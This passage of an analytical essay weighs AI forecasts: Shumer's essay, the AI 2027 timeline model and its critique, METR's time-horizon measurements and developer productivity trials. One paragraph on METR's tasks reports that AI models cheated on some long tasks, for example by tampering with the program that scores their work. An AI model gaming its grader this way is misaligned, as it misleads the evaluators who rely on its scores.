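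Investors were also worried about tariffs that Monday. The Supreme Court had ruled against Trump's earlier tariffs the previous Friday, and he had announced a new rate of 10% that day, which he raised to 15% the next. TheStreet Pro noted that the financial media spent most of Monday blaming tariffs. IBM's 13% fall was the most dramatic, but Rivkin's *Markets Stumble as AI Fears and Tariff Turmoil Rattle Investors* attributes it to Anthropic's announcement that its programming tool could help to modernise COBOL, an old language on which much of IBM's business depends. The S&P 500 had already fallen further, by 1.6%, on 12 February, ten days before the memo that people blame for Monday's fall. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that investors were selling companies that AI might hurt.

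The memo probably did matter, and the best evidence is which shares fell. Tariffs do little direct harm to a food-delivery company or a card network, yet DoorDash and American Express each lost more than 6.5% and Visa lost 4.7%. Tariffs ought to hurt retailers and Apple, which import much of what they sell, but TheStreet Pro's column on the memo describes them as the day's safe havens. The timing also fits. Traders had known about the 15% tariff since Saturday, and Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 still opened roughly level and briefly rose before fears about AI took hold.

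The fall in the S&P 500 doesn't show that investors believed the memo, because share prices can drop enough to make the news when investors become only slightly more worried about a disaster they still think unlikely. In Van Geelen and Shah's story, the stock market loses 38% of its value. If their memo caused the whole 1.0% fall in the index, investors were behaving roughly as if such a crash had become 2.6 percentage points more likely, because 2.6% of 38% is about 1%. This is a crude estimate, and some of the fall surely had other causes, which would make the figure smaller.

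Writers can also use falls like this as evidence in later essays. Shumer had supported his claim that disruption was close by pointing out that frightened investors "wiped out $1 trillion worth of software value in just a week". If frightening stories about AI help to push down share prices, a writer who cites the falling prices as evidence is partly citing the effect of earlier stories, although investors do sometimes know things that other people don't.

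### Readers in government

Pearl notes that JD Vance, the US vice president, said in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. Pearl also cites a Guardian report that *Europe 2031* fed a "feverish discussion" of Europe's dependence on foreign technology during the G7 talks in June 2026, and that unofficial talks between British and German diplomats had drawn on it.

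These readers are few but important, because a few dozen officials can change a policy, which millions of people scrolling past a headline usually can't. But a politician who has read a scenario hasn't necessarily accepted it, and may have read it, like everyone else, because people were talking about it. Showing that *AI 2027* changed American policy would require finding a decision that the government would otherwise have made differently, and Vance's remark doesn't identify one. The evidence that *Europe 2031* influenced policy is a little stronger, since diplomats reportedly used it in their discussions, but those talks were unofficial.

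## What evidence a forecast needs and what these essays offered

To judge a forecast, people need a reason to believe it beforehand and a way to tell afterwards whether it was right. The number or importance of its readers is not evidence of whether it will come true. This invented forecast illustrates most of what people need to judge one: "There is a 30% chance that US unemployment will be above 8% in December 2027."

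A forecast's claim has to be precise, because otherwise people answer different questions without noticing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Employers might keep people on after machines could replace them, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

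Once the date has passed, a forecaster can no longer say "not yet" if the predicted event hasn't happened. The probability helps people decide how strongly to act on the forecast. It also lets them judge many forecasts together, which is necessary because a single outcome can't show that 30% was the wrong number.

Resolution criteria are rules, set in advance, for judging whether a forecast came true. Even the unemployment example needs them, because the government revises its figures. If it first publishes 8.1% and later changes this to 7.9%, each side can cite a figure that supports it, unless they agreed beforehand to use the first.

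All this makes it possible to grade a forecast, but readers also need a reason to believe it. A forecaster can give them one by publishing data that others can check for mistakes. The examples should also be representative. If an AI system did a whole day's work perfectly only one time in a hundred, a million users trying it once each would still produce 10,000 impressive, true stories. A record of past forecasts also helps if it includes the failures.

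### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make them useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

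(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so anyone whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. Suppose a writer thinks mass layoffs have a 70% chance of happening. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying that layoffs are certain gives 0.30. A writer looking for views on X probably has an incentive to exaggerate. Shumer's "I know" would score close to 1 if people could agree on what he had predicted and he turned out to be wrong.

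### Shumer's claims, one by one

The table covers the main claims in Shumer's essay, including two that Fortune cut.

| Claim | Evidence offered | Can anyone grade it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds whole apps while he is away, and they are "usually perfect" | His own experience | Not without the apps and a count of the failures |
| Free AI tools are over a year behind paid ones | None | Yes, by giving both the same test |
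| AI will do most of a managing partner's work "before long" | The expectation of one unnamed lawyer | No |
| An OpenAI model was "instrumental in creating itself" | OpenAI's documentation | Partly, because OpenAI listed the tasks but "instrumental" is vague |
| AI will handle tasks lasting days within a year, weeks within two and months within three | METR's benchmark results | Yes, after settling some details |
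| If AI "kind of works" at a task today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months | None | Yes, for anyone who saved the tasks |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs will go within one to five years | Amodei's prediction | Only after somebody defines the jobs |
| The capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year" | His impression of the latest models | No |
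| Nothing done on a computer is safe "in the medium term" | An argument that AI improves at everything | No |

Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, calls Shumer's evidence "almost entirely personal". That is slightly unfair to the full essay, which also cites METR and OpenAI on what AI can do. But Shumer's evidence is weakest for his claims about jobs, which matter most to his readers. For those he relies on an executive's prediction and a general argument.

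The lawyers show how an honest writer can end up with unrepresentative evidence. Shumer says that partners at major firms contacted him for advice because they had tried AI and could see where it was going. Partners who had tried it and were unimpressed had no reason to write to the head of an AI company. If three partners in a hundred were enthusiasts and only they got in touch, everyone he heard from would be enthusiastic.

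Shumer mentions only the people in the industry who thought Amodei's prediction about jobs was too cautious. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports that several chief executives disputed the prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The same critic had seen Claude Code make basic mistakes three times on the day of writing, and was "far from able to step away for four hours". Shumer tells a different story about his Monday, but both accounts can be true. A month-long log of every task that either of them gave to AI, including the failures, would be better evidence than both stories.

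The claim about OpenAI's model is quoted accurately but is easy to exaggerate. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that said "Codex built itself" an overstatement. Other software companies were already using AI for much the same tasks.

Shumer's best forecast is his extrapolation from METR's results, because it has dates and anyone can look up the results. But he doesn't specify a success rate or say whether a "day" means eight hours of work or twenty-four. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, going from eight hours to twenty-four would take another 11 months.

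METR publishes the uncertainty in its estimates, which Shumer leaves out. It estimated the 50% time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

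Shumer's most testable claim may be that if AI "kind of" works on a task now, it will almost certainly do that task nearly perfectly in six months. Shumer could have published a list of twenty such tasks in February, or someone else could have saved their own, to try again in August. If "almost certainly" means 95%, about nineteen of the twenty should have come out nearly perfect.

### Two claims rewritten

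Here is how somebody might turn Shumer's claims about computer work and "massive disruption" into questions that people can grade:

- Will the number of Americans working as accountants, paralegals, graphic designers and customer service representatives be at least 25% lower in 2030 than in 2025, by the annual averages of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, while total US employment falls by less than 5%?
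- Will an AI system on sale by 31 December 2026 do at least as well as experienced professionals on 80% of a set of 200 unpublished tasks from ten office occupations, according to judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work?

The first question includes a condition about total employment so that an ordinary recession doesn't count as a success for the forecast. If Shumer gave this outcome a 60% chance and it didn't happen, he would score 0.36. The question doesn't cover his other claim, that AI is coming for "significant parts" of screen-based jobs, which could happen without anyone losing their job.

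The second question is only about capability, because Shumer said the capability would come first and the effects on the economy later.

The thresholds are invented, and someone else might prefer a 10% or 50% fall in employment. Shumer's wording fits all of these, so in 2030 his admirers will be able to choose a mild version and his critics an extreme one. Only Shumer could have prevented this, by saying in February 2026 what he meant.

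### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave critics much more to examine. Alongside the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues published five appendices of research and the code for their simulations. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote it because they saw no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

One appendix forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's time horizons at 80% reliability, which were 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends them to the task length at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. Lifland set this length at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half.

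*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal, examined the models' code in June 2025. The forecasters had given more than 40% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second just over 4 and the third about 3.6. Even an endless series of these doublings takes only 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years.

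The starting horizon plays no part in that sum, and the finishing line makes surprisingly little difference. Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's month and a half takes about ten doublings, or 29 months on this curve. Getting to Lifland's ten years takes about sixteen, or 37 months. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's but AI reaches it only eight months later. (The code then brought the dates forward, to allow for AI speeding up AI research.)

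A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, presumably because many of the simulations used other curves, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The *AI 2027* team's *Response to titotal's critique* argues that anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The team thinks doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, so an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be on a much earlier and slower part of the curve. About 36 doublings separate 15 nanoseconds from 15 minutes. If each took 10% less time than the one before, the first would take about 16 years, and the time horizon would take more than 160 years to become infinite.

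That is a good answer to the Reddit experiment, but the main weakness is still that the curve depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10%, and the original model treated the 10% as exactly known. The horizon would become infinite after 90 months with 5%, but after only 30 with 15%, the figure in the caption of a graph on the *AI 2027* website.

The team had two reasons for expecting doublings to speed up. First, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. Second, they think that long projects mostly need the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle one month may not need to learn much more to handle two. titotal doubts this because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones, but neither side had measurements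 to settle the disagreement.

titotal drew six curves that all arguably fitted METR's results to show how little could be concluded from only 11 data points. On one curve, AI passed the thresholds of both forecasters, Jurkovic and Lifland, in mid-2026. On METR's own steady exponential, it reached Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. On another, it levelled off and never reached either. The *AI 2027* team liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog.

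titotal also found that the team's preferred method, which was more complicated, included a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but that the simulations didn't use it. The forecasters had entered their own estimates instead. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, then found the estimates in one of its tables and apologised, but still thought it misleading.

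### What the authors changed

The most important error was in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland assumed that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. Halfway between those points, the code used 3.06 instead of the 1.87 he intended. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which gave a figure of about 0.6 for 2022, implying that AI tools had slowed research. Fixing the error moved the median arrival date by nine months.

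AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports the combined effect of all the corrections, including those suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of having one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

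A shift of 27 months is very large for a forecast of something only a couple of years away. If there is no superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the original forecast will score 0.30 and the corrected one 0.09. If there is one, the original will score 0.20 and the corrected one 0.49.

The team kept the accelerating curve. They admit their thinking about it was underdeveloped when they published, and they now think they should have given it more weight. In their next model, they reduced the central estimate of the speed-up from 10% to 8% per doubling.

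The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, says the way to get a critique as good as titotal's is to post a detailed wrong answer and then listen. He is right about the benefit of publishing, since strangers found a coding error that shifted the forecast by nine months because they had the code. He also thinks titotal sometimes goes too far in demanding that the model match past data.

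But publishing a model also makes a forecast look better supported than it is. titotal worried that casual readers would see the graphs and assume the results were rigorous, and knew of people who had based life decisions on them. The team replied that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes and a model together are better than vibes alone. That is true for people who can examine how the model works. A reader who saw only the 55% in April 2025 would have done better to treat it as the opinion of a few well-informed people who had published their reasoning.

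### Short questions and long ones

Even forecasters with excellent records may be bad at predicting AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record on that question, because it has never been resolved. They contrast it with questions such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a certain exam by a certain year. A forecaster who answers dozens of those learns within months which kinds of reasoning work. Forecasters get no such feedback on AGI, and people may not even agree on whether it has arrived.

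Some evidence suggests that this matters. "Superforecasters" are people with exceptional records on short, clear questions. In one tournament, they discussed the risks of AI with experts in the field for months, and the two groups still disagreed substantially at the end. At least one group must be badly wrong about the probabilities, and their earlier records don't show which. Expertise in AI doesn't settle the matter either. In an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts' and from predictions that had already failed.

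Making a question clear enough to grade also changes it. The forecasting site Metaculus has to define AGI by tests that someone can run, which is an easier target than most people have in mind. In early 2026 its users' median date was about 2033, compared with 2047 in the researchers' survey, and the definition may explain part of the gap.

Early results on long-range questions can also mislead, because an event can happen at any time before the deadline, but forecasters must wait until the deadline to know that it didn't. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. If AI solves one by then, the first group will score 0.04 and the second 0.49, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they will score 0.66 and 0.09.

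A prediction that something will happen by 2040 can come true in any year before then, but it usually can't fail until 2040. Until then, most of the long-range AI predictions that anyone can grade will be ones that came true early, so bold forecasters will look more accurate than they are.

### When a warning is enough

Shumer says people deserve to know about even a 20% chance, which suggests that a warning needs less proof than a forecast. Whether that is true depends on what people are supposed to do in response to the warning.

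Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and completely prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. The expected loss without the precaution is *p* × *L*, so the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

An office worker who earns $30 an hour would lose about $30,000 by spending six months out of work. Shumer recommends a $20 monthly subscription, which costs $120 over the same period. The subscription would be worth buying if it had more than a 0.4% chance (120/30,000) of preventing that loss, so the worker doesn't need a good forecast to decide.

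But he also recommends an hour of practice every day, and 180 hours of this worker's time are worth $5,400. Adding the subscription brings the total to $5,520 and raises the threshold to 18%, just below Shumer's 20%. If the practice averted only a third of the loss, the threshold would be 55%. People who enjoy experimenting, or who save time at work by doing it, can ignore most of this cost, so the advice is good for them at almost any probability.

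His advice to be careful with new debt can be much more expensive to follow. Suppose the same worker delays buying a home to avoid a forced sale that would lose $100,000, and the delay costs $40,000 in extra rent and higher prices. Waiting makes sense only if the chance of having to sell is above 40%. At 20%, the expected loss is $20,000, half the cost of waiting.

These sums also use the worker's own chance of losing the job, which is lower than the chance that AI disrupts office work. If disruption has a 20% chance, and a third of such workers would then lose their jobs, this worker's risk is about 7%. At that risk, the subscription is still worth buying, but delaying the house isn't worthwhile.

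A warning without a probability is therefore enough to decide about the subscription, because the decision is the same at 1% and at 90%. Deciding about the house requires a probability, since 20% and 60% lead to opposite decisions.

Lifland uses law school to make a related point in the AI Futures Project reply. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it is a worse choice if AGI is close. He imagines a student who sees a 10% chance of AGI arriving before graduation and sensibly decides to go anyway. He argues that a student who refuses to think about AGI still makes a bet, because enrolling as usual assumes that AGI is probably far away.

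titotal's own advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that extreme uncertainty should itself mean a non-negligible chance of AGI within our lifetimes, and that most people are doing nothing about it. That is a fair reason to take cheap precautions. It is less helpful with expensive ones, since a "non-negligible" chance could be 3% or 40%.

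Sarma and colleagues warn that governments can justify almost any spending on precautions if they compare every cost with a possible catastrophe. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. The Europe 2031 group wants public investment on a scale the continent has never attempted. To justify that, it needs a plausible story and a well-supported estimate of how likely that story is.

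## Whether capability trends can be extrapolated

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a given kind of work often start from METR's time horizon. Shumer and the *AI 2027* team both took their best forecasts from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the team has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Anyone who extends the trend to predict what AI will do at work assumes both that the trend will continue and that success on METR's tasks carries over to other work, and either assumption could fail while the other holds.

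### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times as fast.

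Skilled people with an average of about five years' experience then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

METR runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks the attempts. It then fits a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success, *p*, falls as the task length, *t*, grows:

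ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the model's results. The slope, *b*, measures how much harder tasks get each time their length doubles. The left side is zero when *p* is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is the task length *t* at which *b* log₂ *t* equals *a*.

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 would succeed at 65% of half-hour tasks, 77% of quarter-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, which the model reaches after 1.39 ÷ 0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of the task length. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes, or a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. On the same curve, 99% success would require tasks of about 18 seconds, which gives some support to Marcus's complaint about the 50% threshold.

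The exact ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is uncertain. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both happened at once, a fivefold gap would shrink to about 1.6-fold.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours, though the AI usually finishes them several times faster. That success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, so running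 it again would help only with the inconsistent third.

### One hour in February 2025

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it will be about 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months. In June 2026, sixteen months after the release, it would be about 5 hours with a seven-month doubling time and 16 hours with a four-month one. By June 2027, it would be 16 hours (two working days) or 128 hours (more than three working weeks).

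The estimates for the first four models below are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of 228 tasks. The last is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | METR's 50% horizon (95% interval) | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours (0.5–1.8) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
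| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours (1.2–3.4) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–66) | 3.3 | 8.0 |

Every central estimate after the starting point is above even the four-month trend. In January, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of passing 15 hours by the end of 2026, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had come close. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) notes that METR first put the model at about 14.5 hours, then in March corrected a mistake in its analysis.

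The doubling time depends on the starting year. METR estimates 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. With METR's old task set, it was 165 days from 2023, so changing the tasks shortened it by about 20%. The change made the trend line steeper because it lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

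### Why METR's tasks ran out

To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running short of tasks too hard for the models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take over 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of the 31, and the lengths of the rest were estimates. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

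This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. If a model passes most of the hardest tasks, its horizon could be just above the length of those tasks or far above it. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI). On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The four-month trend reached 16 hours in June 2026, and METR could not reliably check it beyond that point.

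Long tasks also give an AI more chances to cheat, such as by tampering with the program that scores its work. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR checks for cheating and corrects the scores when it finds any, but undetected cheating still counts as success.

The wide intervals matter less for comparing models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* criticizes the benchmark, and a reply to it on the LessWrong forum points out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for all the models. If METR happened to choose tasks that suit AI, every horizon is too high, but the order of the models is probably still right.

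Doubling every time horizon does not change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how the trend is affected by errors in the times people took to complete the tasks. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would affect the doubling time.

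But all these checks reuse METR's data. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence up to August and found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample (73%) came from METR's programme. These measurements are useful, but if the way METR chooses tasks is misleading, the problem affects all 52 results.

Costa also found that only seven of his 62 systems had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used in training. AI companies have been using more computing power every year, and extrapolating a trend over time assumes that they will continue to do so. If investors stopped funding this growth, seven systems would be too few to work out how much the trend would slow.

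In November 2026, METR responded to its shortage of hard tasks by reporting results on new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

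### Is the curve about to flatten?

Exponential growth can't continue forever, so the question is when it will slow. On an S-curve, growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If *h* is the current horizon and *L* is the ceiling, the growth rate is below its initial value by the fraction *h*/*L*. With a ceiling of 100 hours, growth would be 1% slower when the horizon was one hour and 25% slower when it was 25 hours, only two doublings below the ceiling. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a slowdown would be hard to detect much before the horizon reached 25 hours.

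*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania preprint that Hammond thought events had debunked, tried to find the ceiling by fitting an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. The curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, and its growth slows after that date.

An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the best models' horizons rose from about 1.6 hours in April 2025 to 2.3 hours in August, so an inflection point between those months would put the ceiling somewhere between three and five hours. The latest model in the preprint came out on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days later with an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the old tasks, and Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the new ones. The change of tasks explains only a little of that gap, so this version of the S-curve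 was wrong.

Ge and colleagues used a method that made an early ceiling more likely. They minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. An error of 20% is 40 minutes for a model with a 200-minute horizon but less than a minute for one with a 4-minute horizon. After squaring, the first error counts 2,500 times as much, so the shape of the curve depends almost entirely on the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their fit and METR's are not directly comparable.

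They also proposed a more credible version, which treats an AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason at length. The first curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that the second would do so in June 2026. METR's November results, five months after that date, show no sign of a slowdown, though that is a short time to look for one.

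Ge and colleagues argue more broadly that a series of S-curves can look like one exponential, as long as somebody keeps finding new methods. Continued growth doesn't refute this, since we can always credit it to a new method. But the ceiling is less useful as a forecast, because nobody can say when the methods will run out. They call continued exponential improvement plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

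*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. It attributed the recent pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and a program rewards its successes. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this can use ten times as much and still have 90% left. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can at most double it without buying more computers. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That period is not over yet, but the argument is a better reason for caution than the shape of a fitted curve.

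### From test tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge and have an answer that a program can check. Most office work isn't like that. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of a given length, AI models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks.

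METR also tested models on some of its own software jobs. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the staff who maintained the code, so a job that takes a contractor five hours might take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. METR says its horizons are closest to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time. An AI with a five-hour horizon is therefore much further from replacing an experienced employee than a reader might assume.

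Overestimating AI's time horizon by a constant factor is less serious than it looks, because AI makes up a factor of *f* in log₂ *f* doublings. A tenfold error takes 3.3 doublings to make up, which is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. Shumer's claim that law is about a year behind programming implies that the factor is small and constant. He would be badly wrong if law also improved more slowly, because the gap would then grow.

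Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even inside AI companies, horizons in actual use are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. He compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon was only about 12 minutes on 1 September, and from June to October it grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

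With a four-month doubling time, a constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of only 20 months. The slower growth is the more serious challenge, but the data for it covers four months at one company. Naam's long horizons also don't come from METR. He or others calculated them from an index of many benchmarks. Some of the jobs that people give an AI may be impossible. If 15% are, the AI needs to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Employees may also hand over harder work as AI improves, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks, as Newsroom America notes.

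A subtler problem is that equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the existing ones. Horizons would rise sharply if month-long projects were hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, and would stall if month-long projects were far more difficult.

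In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps as degrees Celsius do. If so, nobody can say whether AI's "true" ability is growing exponentially. This doesn't prevent forecasts of time horizons, because the length of a task means something on its own. But forecasting the effects on society also requires a way to translate task length into consequences, which METR's chart doesn't provide.

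### Experienced developers, with and without AI

A more direct test is whether people finish tasks sooner with AI, which METR measured in 2025 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of those who used it worked in the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

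The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when using AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Marcus accused Shumer of leaving out this study.

The contractors' times help explain the result. These developers knew their code so well that explaining a job to an AI and checking its work could take longer than doing the job themselves. The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down beginners, or experts working on unfamiliar code. It also used models with horizons of about an hour, so it provides very little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

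The developers' mistake about their own speed is likely to matter for longer. They had used AI on some tasks and not on others, yet they still misjudged whether it made them faster or slower. The confidence of Shumer and other programmers that AI has transformed their work should therefore count for less than a timed comparison.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

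METR, whose *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to this work, thought these figures probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If the trial leaves out the tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving will look too small. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task hard to define. An hour spent supervising three agents could be counted as one hour or three.

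### Professional work outside software

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark is the best check on whether AI progress extends beyond programming. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. An AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

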